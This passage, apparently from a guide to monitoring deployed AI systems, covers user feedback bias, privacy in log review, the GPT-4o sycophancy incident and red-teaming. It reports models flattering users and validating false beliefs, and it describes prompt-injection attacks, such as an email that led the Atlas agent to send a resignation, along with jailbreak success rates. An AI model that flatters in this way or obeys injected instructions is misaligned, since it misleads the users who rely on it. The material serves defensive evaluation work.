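| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether it states the legal deadline for claims |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether people who can't use it wait longer for help |

The most basic gap is the lack of agreed methods. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do when something unusual appeared. Many teams have no reliable correct answers to compare live responses with, because labels arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. They also struggle to decide what level of a measurement is normal and how far it may move before someone has to act. The railway company would have to settle these points itself, for example by deciding to call in a named engineer if the failure rate stays above 6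 per cent for two days.

Other gaps are organisational. Logs are scattered over many servers and services, so a team may not be able to trace a bad response to the machine that produced it. Monitoring costs money, and customers rarely ask for it. Companies have little reason to publish their incidents. The public databases that collect incidents each use different criteria, and they can't show how common a failure is. One participant remarked that knowledge of incidents depends heavily on news coverage.

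Workshop participants talked more about human factors, such as how people use a system and what they believe about it, while the papers focused more on security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected human factors. The organisers chose many of the participants and worked from notes, so their material shows which problems experts mention but not how often those problems occur. It also contains no procedure that a developer could follow.

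One need they list is to compare test results from before release with measurements from afterwards, so that each can improve the other. Deployment Simulation provides this comparison, at least for OpenAI. Vadlamani and colleagues, who use the six NIST categories for audits, want developers to go further and treat each requirement as a limit with a known risk of error. The railway company would then report with 95 per cent confidence that the assistant reveals bookings in fewer than 3 of every 100,000 responses, instead of reporting that it is safe, and would update the figure continually.

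### What engineers may read

All these measurements require access to conversations, which may contain medical details, passwords or business secrets. The law may forbid a company to share activity logs without consent, and its contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. In 2025, Anthropic's own privacy rules kept its engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to trace three faults in its service.

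Removing names from conversations doesn't fully protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of an agent's actions could be enough for an outsider to identify the user. Similarly, a message that mentions taking the 6.12 train from a village station with a guide dog would identify the writer to others in the village. Software that looks for personal information can also recognise a telephone number more easily than a sexual fantasy, so it misses much of what people would want to keep private.

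Some tools, such as Clio, which Anthropic built for its Claude models, therefore show staff only summaries of many conversations. The railway company could build a simple version by having a model describe each conversation in one sentence without personal details, grouping similar sentences, and showing engineers only the groups that include at least 50 travellers. The engineers might learn, without reading any messages, that 400 people had trouble with refunds for missed connections.

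The minimum of 50 also hides every fault that affects fewer than 50 people. With a minimum of 5, engineers would see more faults, but a group that small could reveal who was in it. Clio's developers call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". They also note that the tool can't determine for certain what a user intended, and that patterns in conversations with Claude may not hold for other systems. Clio is better suited to showing what people use a system for than to finding the cause of a particular bad answer.

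Another option is to let a grader process every conversation and have people read only those it flags. False alarms then reduce users' privacy. In the example of the revealed bookings, staff would read 1,090 conversations to find 90 real cases, so they would read 1,000 travellers' messages unnecessarily. A more accurate grader, or a second one that removes most of the false flags, protects users as well as saving work. People may not need to read many conversations to estimate rates. OpenAI removed identifying details automatically before its analysis and published only totals.

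Privacy choices also affect which conversations a team can measure. If people who discuss illness or legal trouble are more likely to refuse the use of their data, the sample will contain too few such conversations, and the measured failure rate may be too low. The team can't read the missing conversations to check. It can report what share of traffic the sample covers, and compare the included and excluded conversations without reading them, using data such as language, length and the number of technical errors. When a traveller complains about an answer, the company can also ask for permission to read that one conversation.

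## Collecting feedback that represents the users

A grader can check whether the railway assistant quoted the right fare, but not whether the traveller understood the answer or caught the train. Only travellers know that, and most of them don't report it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. The 372 people in the sample gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of 36,000 responses, or 0.6 per cent, and only 2 per cent of conversations included a rating. Before a company acts on such ratings, it needs to know how the people who give them differ from those who don't.

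### Seven channels and whom they miss

| Channel | Who uses it | Who or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | People with a strong reaction who notice the button | People in a hurry, and those with no strong opinion |
| Written reports | People with a problem and the patience to describe it | People who give up, or who find writing hard |
| Random surveys | Active users who accept an invitation | People who ignore invitations or have stopped using the product |
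| Side-by-side choices | Users willing to read two answers | Faults that show only later |
| Opt-in early testers | Enthusiasts | Casual and cautious users |
| Recruited panels | People whom the developer selects and often pays | People who are hard to recruit, and needs that the set tasks leave out |
| Behaviour, such as repeating a request | Nearly everyone who uses the product | The reason for the behaviour |

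Far more people give feedback when asked. In a trial described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), participants who had agreed to give feedback submitted 96 forms for 111 conversations. One form could cover several conversations, so the forms may have covered more than 96 of them.

Panels also let a developer hide which version people are using, which removes the influence of a model's name and reputation. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was stiff and robotic. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, had 490 paid evaluators take part in a double-blind comparison of 850 conversations. But paid evaluators haven't spent months getting used to the old model, so a panel can't fully reproduce what upset regular users.

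Users' behaviour provides feedback from the most people but is the hardest to interpret. A traveller who asks the same question twice may have received a bad answer, or may be checking a second train. Nam and colleagues used a model to label users' follow-up messages as positive, neutral or negative, since a developer who replies that the code still doesn't work is in effect rating the previous response. About 7 per cent of all messages were negative and 1 per cent were positive, which together gave more than 13 times as many signals as the feedback buttons.

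The model labelled pasted error messages as angry until the team separated them from the user's own words. Two people then checked 50 messages with each label and agreed with the model on 75 per cent of them. They disagreed with a quarter of the neutral labels, and since most messages had that label, the method probably misses many opinions. Nam and colleagues recommend the method for finding conversations worth studying, not as a complete measure of satisfaction.

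### Happiness tracking surveys and HEART

Google's guidance on monitoring lists happiness tracking surveys and the HEART framework as two ways to take account of users' experience. Google began developing the surveys in 2006, and by 2014 dozens of its products used them (Müller and Sedley, 2014, *HaTS*). The surveys address the main weakness of a permanent feedback form, which mostly attracts people who have a problem at that moment.

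To run the survey, a team randomly divides its users among the weeks of the year and invites a different group each week. It samples users rather than visits, so someone who opens the product once that week is about as likely to be selected as someone who opens it every hour. The team does not invite the same person again for 12 weeks, so it can invite at most about 8 per cent of users in any week. Müller and Sedley usually aim for 400 or 1,000 responses in the period they are studying, which gives a margin of error of about 5 or 3 percentage points respectively.

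The survey asks how satisfied or dissatisfied people are overall, with seven labelled answers from "Extremely dissatisfied" to "Extremely satisfied". Two optional questions then ask what frustrates them and what they like best, and 40 to 60 per cent of respondents answer these. Staff sort hundreds of the answers into categories and count them to find the most common frustrations. People who used one Google product in a particular language were much less satisfied than those who used it in other languages, and an investigation found numerous faults in that version of the interface.

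Random invitations don't guarantee a random sample of answers. Müller and Sedley acknowledge that many people may overlook the invitation and that frequent visitors see it more often, so heavy users are probably over-represented. *To Smiley, Or Not To Smiley?* explains that Google later added smiley faces to the satisfaction scale to raise response rates. Google then had to study whether the faces changed people's answers.

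Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu developed the HEART framework at Google because page views and weekly user counts are poor measures of how well a product serves people. *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale* (2010) gives HEART's five categories as happiness, engagement, adoption, retention and task success.

| Category | Example from Google | Possible measure for the railway assistant |
|---|---|---|
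| Happiness | Weekly satisfaction survey about a personalised home page | Satisfaction on a seven-point scale |
| Engagement | Share of active Gmail users who visited on at least five days in a week | Trips per traveller on which the assistant was consulted |
| Adoption | New visitors to Google Finance during the crash of 2008 | Travellers who complete a first refund claim |
| Retention | Share of one week's users who are still active three months later | Travellers who return for their next journey |
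| Task success | Search errors in Google Maps with one search box instead of two | Claims completed without a call to staff |

A team doesn't need all five. Rodden and colleagues recommend first agreeing on a goal, then deciding what would signal success, and only then choosing a metric. The railway company's goal might be that travellers get refunds without help. The signal would be a completed claim, and the metric would be the share of started claims completed within a day.

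Starting with the metric can lead a team to reward confusion. Page views or messages to a chatbot may rise because people like a feature or because they are lost in it. In the Google coding assistant, conversations with negative messages lasted about 10 turns on average, compared with 4 for neutral ones. The timing of a survey also matters. Satisfaction with Google's personalised home page fell after a redesign but recovered as people got used to it. The team kept the new design, but a survey in the first week alone would have supported dropping it.

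### When dissatisfied users rate more often

Suppose the railway assistant has 10,000 conversations and fails in 5 per cent of them. One in ten users leaves a rating after a failure, but only one in a hundred does after a good answer:

| | Conversations | Share that users rate | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Went well | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.45% | 145 |

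Failures make up 50 of the 145 ratings, or about 34 per cent, which is almost seven times the true rate. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct this. With a million conversations, the margin of error would be smaller, but the share would still be about 34 per cent.

The company can correct the estimate if it knows how much more often people rate failures:

true failure rate = s / (s + k × (1 − s))

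Here s is the share of ratings that come from failed conversations, and k is how many times as likely a failed conversation is to be rated as a successful one. With s = 0.345 and k = 10, the estimated failure rate is 5 per cent. If the company guessed that k was 5, the estimate would be 9.5 per cent, and if it guessed 20, the estimate would be 2.6 per cent. To measure k, the company has to grade a random sample of conversations, including unrated ones, and that sample would also give the failure rate directly.

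A change in rating habits can also look like a change in quality. Suppose the company makes the thumbs-up button more prominent, and satisfied travellers begin to rate 2 per cent of conversations instead of 1. Failures then drop from 34 to 21 per cent of ratings, although the assistant fails as often as before.

### Reweighting, and what it can't repair

If some groups give more feedback than others, a team can give each group the weight it has among users. Suppose half of the assistant's users are commuters, who supply 90 per cent of the feedback, and the other half are occasional travellers, who supply 10 per cent. Of the commuters who respond, 80 per cent are satisfied, compared with 60 per cent of the occasional travellers. The raw figure is

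0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78 per cent,

but weighting the groups equally gives

0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 per cent.

Each commuter's response counts as 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 responses and each occasional traveller's as 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The new figure is less precise because half of it now depends on a tenth of the responses. With 1,000 responses, its margin of error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a random sample of the same size.

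Reweighting relies on respondents being typical of their group, and it can make the estimate worse if they are not. Suppose that satisfied occasional travellers are half as likely to respond as dissatisfied ones. The 60 per cent satisfaction among occasional travellers who responded would then correspond to 75 per cent in the whole group. If the commuters' figure is accurate, overall satisfaction is 77.5 per cent, so the raw figure of 78 was nearly right and the reweighted figure of 70 is 7.5 points too low.

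Reweighting feedback can't recover the views of a group that gave none, or of people who tried the assistant once and never came back. It also can't correct for a characteristic that nobody recorded. If users misjudge the quality of an answer, reweighting can give a more accurate estimate of how common that mistake is, but it can't correct it.

Frequency of use is a good first characteristic to record. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey about AI assistants, 81 per cent of those who finished were daily users, compared with 29 per cent of those who stopped partway. *Mind the Style* (2026) found that people who used chatbots more often were more satisfied with the chatbot in its experiment. These results suggest that long surveys overstate satisfaction. *Beyond Benchmarks* found no significant difference in satisfaction with ChatGPT between those who finished and those who stopped, but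 only 20 of those who stopped had rated it, too few to settle the question.

The evidence on gender is mixed. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) concludes from earlier research that men and women do not differ in any single, stable way in how they respond to chatbots. But *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that gender, education and cultural region were the characteristics most consistently linked to the values people wanted from AI. Respondents with graduate or professional degrees asked more often for truthfulness and less often for politeness, so a model tuned on their ratings might seem cold to others.

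Weighting feedback by gender also leaves out people who don't use chatbots. A survey in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) found that women were over-represented among those who had never used one. A company that wants to know why these people don't use chatbots has to recruit them outside the product.

### Why satisfied users don't prove good behaviour

Suppose the assistant tells a traveller that a two-hour delay entitles her to a full refund, when the rules allow only half. She gives the answer a thumbs-up and learns of the mistake three weeks later, when she is unlikely to change her rating. Even a perfectly representative survey at the end of the conversation would have the same problem, because she would complete it before learning of the mistake.

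Users' satisfaction can be only loosely related to whether they got what they needed. In the *Mind the Style* experiment, task success did not significantly predict satisfaction with the chatbot. Nam and colleagues warn that a developer may be pleased with a plausible answer that contains a subtle error, or annoyed by a correct one that is hard to understand.

Users can even rate harmful conversations more highly than average. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated. They looked for conversations that might give people false beliefs, or in which people left moral judgements or important personal decisions to the model. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote messages to a romantic partner that the user appeared to send unchanged.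 In every category, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The share of positive ratings was also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs from the conversation. When users had acted on the model's advice or judgement against their own values, the share was well below average, often because they regretted what they had done. People can therefore report some harms once they notice them, but a person with a false belief usually doesn't know it is false.

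The study has several limits. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The classifier made mistakes, and the people who rate conversations are not typical of all users. Severe cases were also rare: in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000.

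To catch such harms, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the user's immediate approval. The railway company could ask travellers again after their claims are decided, and have staff check a random sample of highly rated answers against the compensation rules.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned how misleading users' approval can be when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In an example that Willison reproduced, it praised part of a joke plan to sell excrement as a novelty gift as "pure genius".

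OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the cause. In one stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things.

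Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. Memory also contributed in some cases. OpenAI's early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's tests before release gave little warning. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings had also been used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in the test.

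Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for it. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to a few testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

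The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of it. On Monday the company began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

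OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more people test models before release, and offer users a choice of personalities. The longer account of 2 May added these commitments:

- OpenAI would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good.
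- It would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which interested users could try a model and comment on it before release.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

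The live figures came from a random sample of responses, so they didn't depend on who chose to press a button. However, they were preliminary. If OpenAI used the same scoring method in training, the model may also have learned to satisfy the scorer in ways a person would not consider honest. People who had not seen the scoring rules could check this by grading some of the same responses.

OpenAI later extended its tests to related harms. In October 2025, it reported that working with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress had reduced undesired responses by 65 to 80 per cent. It also introduced evaluations for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built these evaluations from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't show how often failures occur in ordinary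 use.

These results show that OpenAI now measures and trains against sycophancy. They don't show whether it has run the alpha phase it promised or ever blocked a release because testers were uneasy. OpenAI also still trains on users' behaviour. GPT-5's router learns partly from when users switch models and which responses they prefer, and partly from measured correctness.

The complaints about GPT-5 in August show why developers can't base such decisions on user satisfaction alone. Some of the people who missed GPT-4o may have missed its flattery, while others may have preferred its style for good reasons. OpenAI could not have distinguished between these groups from a fall in ratings after the change.

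### What ratings are good for

Despite these problems, developers should not ignore ratings, which come from real tasks, cost little, and can reveal faults that no tester thought of. For instance, Claude Code users noticed a decline in 2026 that Anthropic's evaluations had missed. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong.

Ratings can also improve a model when users can judge what they are rating and the developer combines the ratings with other evidence. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) note in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false statements, together with other labelled data, to make GPT-4 invent facts less often than GPT-3.5. A user who knows the subject can recognise a false date more easily than flattery.

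Training on people's preferences doesn't always encourage harmful agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the responses people would favour and can serve as a reward in training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit responses that take over a user's judgement, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to select among them. This selection didn't make responses that take over a user's judgement much more or less common, so the preference model offered little protection against them. It had been trained to favour honest and harmless responses as well as helpful ones, so the result doesn't show that training on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be safe.

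Selection bias affects comparisons less than it affects absolute figures. In an A/B test, the same kinds of people should rate both versions, so much of the bias cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the new version changes who rates, for example by annoying some users so much that they leave before rating.

Comparisons over time are riskier. Among the Claude conversations that users rated, those that risked distorting users' beliefs or decisions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. One possibility is that Claude made fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people gave ratings to complain about mistakes, and personal conversations became a larger share of those rated.

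A sudden rise in thumbs-down ratings gives the railway company good reason to investigate. If the failure rate in the earlier example doubled to 10 per cent while rating habits stayed the same, the number of rated failures would double from 50 to 100. The company should then use a random sample to find out how common the fault is. It should not reward the model for every thumbs-up.

### Designing the feedback form

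The feedback form affects who responds and what they report. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration between the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and eBay. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which asked for feedback. Then 24 eBay experts, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each assessed three products on 11 points, such as how easy the form was to find. Thirteen American eBay users then tried a prototype in one-hour video interviews. Each imagined a problem, such as an offensive or inaccurate response, and showed how they would report it.

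Participants readily used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to rate unhelpful answers. When a problem seemed harmful or technical, some looked for another way to report it, because they thought the buttons were only for voting. The most serious faults may therefore be missing from the button data. Many feedback forms made this worse by having no category for bias or harm, or by hiding that category in a submenu. Participants also disagreed about whether they were rating one response or the whole feature, which makes a thumbs-down hard to interpret.

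Unclear wording also caused problems. Some products offered categories such as "Being lazy" without explaining what they meant for a model. In the prototype, participants took "Unsafe" to mean physical danger and overlooked online threats such as harassment. Other forms submitted the vote before showing people what the company would do with their data.

Frik and colleagues recommend visible thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, with a separate "Report a problem" option for serious cases. After a vote, a form should offer six to eight common reasons, let users choose several, and include "Other" and a text box. Filling in the form should be optional, since users who think they must explain a vote may leave without voting. The categories for harm and bias should stay even if users seldom choose them. The company should also thank users, explain how it will use their comments, and let them withdraw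 a mistaken vote.

These are sensible recommendations for making a form easier to use, but the study didn't test whether they produce more feedback or a more representative sample. All 13 participants used eBay and were between 36 and 70 years old. eBay funded the work, employed two of the four authors, and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information. To limit bias, the researchers from outside eBay ran the user tests.

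Even with a better form, the company still chooses the questions. Cooper and Zafiroglu drew on a survey of 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and an analysis of the interface. They concluded that its buttons encouraged quick, individual comments on performance and discouraged discussion among users. For example, a traveller can report that the assistant refused her refund, but she has no obvious way to debate with other passengers and the company whether software should decide refunds at all. That debate would require a public meeting or a deliberative panel.

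The railway company could test the recommendations by randomly showing travellers either its old form or a new one. It should compare both the number of responses and how closely each group of respondents matches all travellers in language, frequency of travel and screen reader use. If the new form doubles the responses but nearly all the extra ones come from daily commuters, the company will learn little new about other travellers.

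## Adversarial testing by the developer

Random samples and feedback forms show how a product serves normal users but reveal little about deliberate misuse, which few users attempt. Developers therefore also attack their own products. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for product teams, covers both malicious input and input that is harmful by accident. An explicitly adversarial request openly breaks a rule or tries to trick the model. An implicitly adversarial request looks innocent but touches on subjects such as health, money or religion, where a careless answer can hurt someone.

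*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team imitates ordinary users as well as attackers. Its members have posed as a chatbot user in distress. They have also asked an image generator for a secretary and a boss, running each prompt 50 times, to see which gender it gave each. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful content is probably worse when it results from a harmless request than from a hostile one.

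### What the failure rate measures

An adversarial test set collects requests that the product is likely to handle badly, while a representative set copies the mix of requests that users send. The failure rate on an adversarial set therefore depends largely on how well the testers chose the requests. A product that fails on 10 per cent of them might fail one real user in ten thousand.

The choice of attacks can also distort comparisons between versions. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts meant to get past its earlier models, then compared old and new models on those prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models were therefore likely to do worse. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This makes Astra's own score more credible, but the comparison with older models would be fair only if testers put the same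 effort into new attacks on each version.

### Google's workflow, applied to a recipe assistant

Suppose a company offers a recipe assistant that must never suggest a dish containing an allergen the user has named. Google's workflow starts with a product's policies and the ways the product could break them. The team therefore lists six ways the assistant could break its allergen policy, from hidden ingredients to allergies that it forgets. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly advise starting from the possible harm and working back to the attacks that could cause it, because this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a favourite technique.

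Next, the team varies the inputs. Google wants the prompts to cover common and rare uses and many topics and cultures, and to vary in length, vocabulary and ways of asking. The team might include a three-word request for soup and a long message about a school party with four allergic children. It can first run existing public test sets for a baseline, then write a few dozen prompts of its own for each failure mode and have a model produce variations. It should check the full set for duplicates and gaps, since a set mostly about peanuts would barely test how the system handles sesame.

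Google also recommends prompts that resemble real requests, because filters easily catch openly abusive ones. For example, a tester could mention a fish allergy and ask for a Caesar salad, since the dressing often contains anchovies. This is a better test than mentioning a peanut allergy and asking for peanut biscuits, which is too easy.

The team then generates the outputs. It runs 40 prompts for each failure mode five times, which gives 1,200 responses.

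Annotation means labelling each response by the kind of failure it contains. A program can compare most ingredient lists with a table of allergens and pass doubtful cases, such as an unspecified stock cube, to a person. Google warns that automatic classifiers may be inaccurate for loosely defined ideas such as hate speech, and wants people to check the labels the classifier is unsure of. But *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Meier-Hellstern, 2023) reports that human safety ratings varied with the raters' backgrounds and sometimes differed from those of experts. A cook can settle whether a sauce contains fish, but a majority vote on whether a joke is offensive may hide the view of the group it targets.

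In the final step, the team reports the results and uses them to choose repairs:

| Failure mode | Example | Failures in 200 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden ingredient | Caesar salad for someone allergic to fish | 34 |
| Bad substitution | Almond butter in place of dairy butter, despite a nut allergy | 12 |
| Forgotten allergy | The user named it 20 messages earlier | 50 |
| Another person's allergy | The user is cooking for a sister who can't eat eggs | 4 |
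| Insistence | The user argues that a little won't hurt | 6 |
| Outside text | An imported recipe contains instructions to ignore allergies | 20 |

The assistant failed in 126 of 1,200 responses, or 10.5 per cent, but this total is nearly meaningless because it depends on the mix of tests. If the team added 200 more responses about forgotten allergies and a quarter of them failed, the rate would rise to 12.6 per cent even though the product hadn't changed. The separate rows are more useful, and they suggest that the company should first store allergies outside the conversation, where they can't drop out of a summary, and check every recipe against them before the user sees it.

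The last steps in Google's guide are reporting the results and choosing repairs. The guide presents the results partly as evidence for launch decisions. It has no step for repeating the test after release, which is a serious omission for a product that keeps changing.

### Experts, diverse testers and automated attackers

A team can get its attacks from security and subject-matter experts, from people of many backgrounds, or from software. Each source finds problems that the others tend to miss.

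| | Expert red team | Diverse testers | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Deep, but in few areas | Languages, cultures and needs that the experts don't know | Very many attempts at goals that someone has defined |
| Cost | High for each exercise | Recruiting, guidance and people to read the results | High to build, low for each attack |
| Repeatability | Poor, since people vary | Poor | Good, if the team keeps the attacks and settings |
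| Novelty | New kinds of harm, and attacks that combine several weaknesses | Harms that insiders don't recognise | New attacks, provided that software can score their success |

Microsoft's experience supports the case for experts. By October 2024 its red team had conducted more than 80 operations on over 100 products. In one, it combined three weaknesses in different parts of a system to extract users' private data. In another, it got into a video-processing product through outdated ordinary software, a weakness that no test of the model would have exposed. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. They also found that a model can grade hate speech adequately but is less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where the team relies on specialists.

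Diverse testers help find what Google's researchers call "unknown unknowns". Meier-Hellstern describes how community groups contribute examples, which Google's tools then expand into large test sets covering many regions and cultures. Starting with people's examples seems sensible, because a model asked to invent offensive stereotypes will mostly reproduce those in its training data. Without such testers, a developer can miss failures and wrongly conclude that a model is safe. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in four languages, their English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but it may not do so for languages with far less training text.

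Automated attackers have improved most. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained only to attack other models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and its targets for resisting while still finishing their tasks, so each side faced a steadily stronger opponent. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. OpenAI then had GPT-Red and human red-teamers attack GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, which were not part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of the scenarios, and the humans in 13 per cent.

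OpenAI's post doesn't report how much time or how many attempts each side had, so GPT-Red isn't necessarily more skilful per attempt. Even so, the result shows that a developer who relies only on people will miss many working attacks. Every scenario had a goal that software could check, such as whether an agent sent a file to the wrong place, so GPT-Red's success doesn't show whether software can judge if a reply would make a bereaved user feel worse.

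Large developers now combine these methods. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team ran 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. It relies mainly on people who explore without a fixed script, and supplements their work with automated attacks. To test the agent in its Chrome browser, Google starts with attacks written by security researchers, expands them with language models, and prioritizes those that could affect many people or do great harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that manual testing exposes people to disturbing material, so red teams need mental health support and the freedom to stop.

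### Why a released product needs new attacks

The ordinary tests in earlier sections, which check things like fares and timetables, can stay useful for years. Adversarial tests can go out of date sooner because attackers try to evade them. Google Cloud therefore regularly updates its red-team methods, and points out that an attack that is relatively harmless today could become devastating later. A model upgrade can also weaken a defence even if the defence itself hasn't changed. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger Phi-3 models generally followed instructions better, which made them more helpful but may also make them easier to manipulate.

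New tools and data sources matter mainly because of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. If the railway assistant reads three outside sources and can take four kinds of action, a tester has 12 combinations of source and action to try. Connecting travellers' calendars as a fourth source raises the number to 16 and lets anyone who can send a traveller an invitation add text that the model will read.

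OpenAI faces this problem on a much larger scale with Atlas, its web browser, whose agent can read almost any page and act on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle of attack and repair for the released product. An automated attacker proposes an attack, and a simulator returns a full record of the reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response. The attacker revises the attack several times before finalizing it. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that succeed and uses these records to improve its monitoring, instructions and other safeguards. It can also add techniques it sees real attackers using to the cycle.

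In one test, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. A hostile email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. After discovering a new class of attacks, OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025.

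OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. This access helps OpenAI find weaknesses before outsiders do, but the attacker's success rate may overstate what an outsider would achieve. A test against a real product is better evidence. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the live machine. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 to be sold for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

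Testing agents on the open internet could harm other people's sites, so Google has built a closed copy of the online services an agent would use. It is also introducing "Buddy Agents", programs that record what the tested agent does and check whether it follows the rules.

A team needs to test with both old and new attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company reran jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse) from earlier testing on Astra. It also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Old attacks, which a team can add to its regression tests, show whether past repairs still hold, but they give little information about how well the model resists new ones.

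Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI expects this work to end. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and doubts that anyone will fully "solve" it. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make an attack take more effort or money than it is worth to the attacker. By this standard, the railway company might accept a weakness that takes a week's work to exploit and yields one free cup of coffee, but not one that yields unlimited refunds.

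### Attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal. Its meaning depends on what counts as one attack, because a real attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A defence that stops 99 attacks out of 100 will probably fail at least once against someone who tries 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

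Real attempts are not independent, and published figures show how much this matters. According to The Decoder, a test by the security firm Gray Swan found that strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 as follows:

| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The prediction is close for 10 attempts but badly wrong for 100, probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. If attacks had a 2 per cent chance per attempt in half of the scenarios and never worked in the others, the average would still be 1 per cent. But 100 attempts would succeed in only 43 per cent of scenarios instead of 63 per cent, because repeated attempts would not help in the half where attacks never work.

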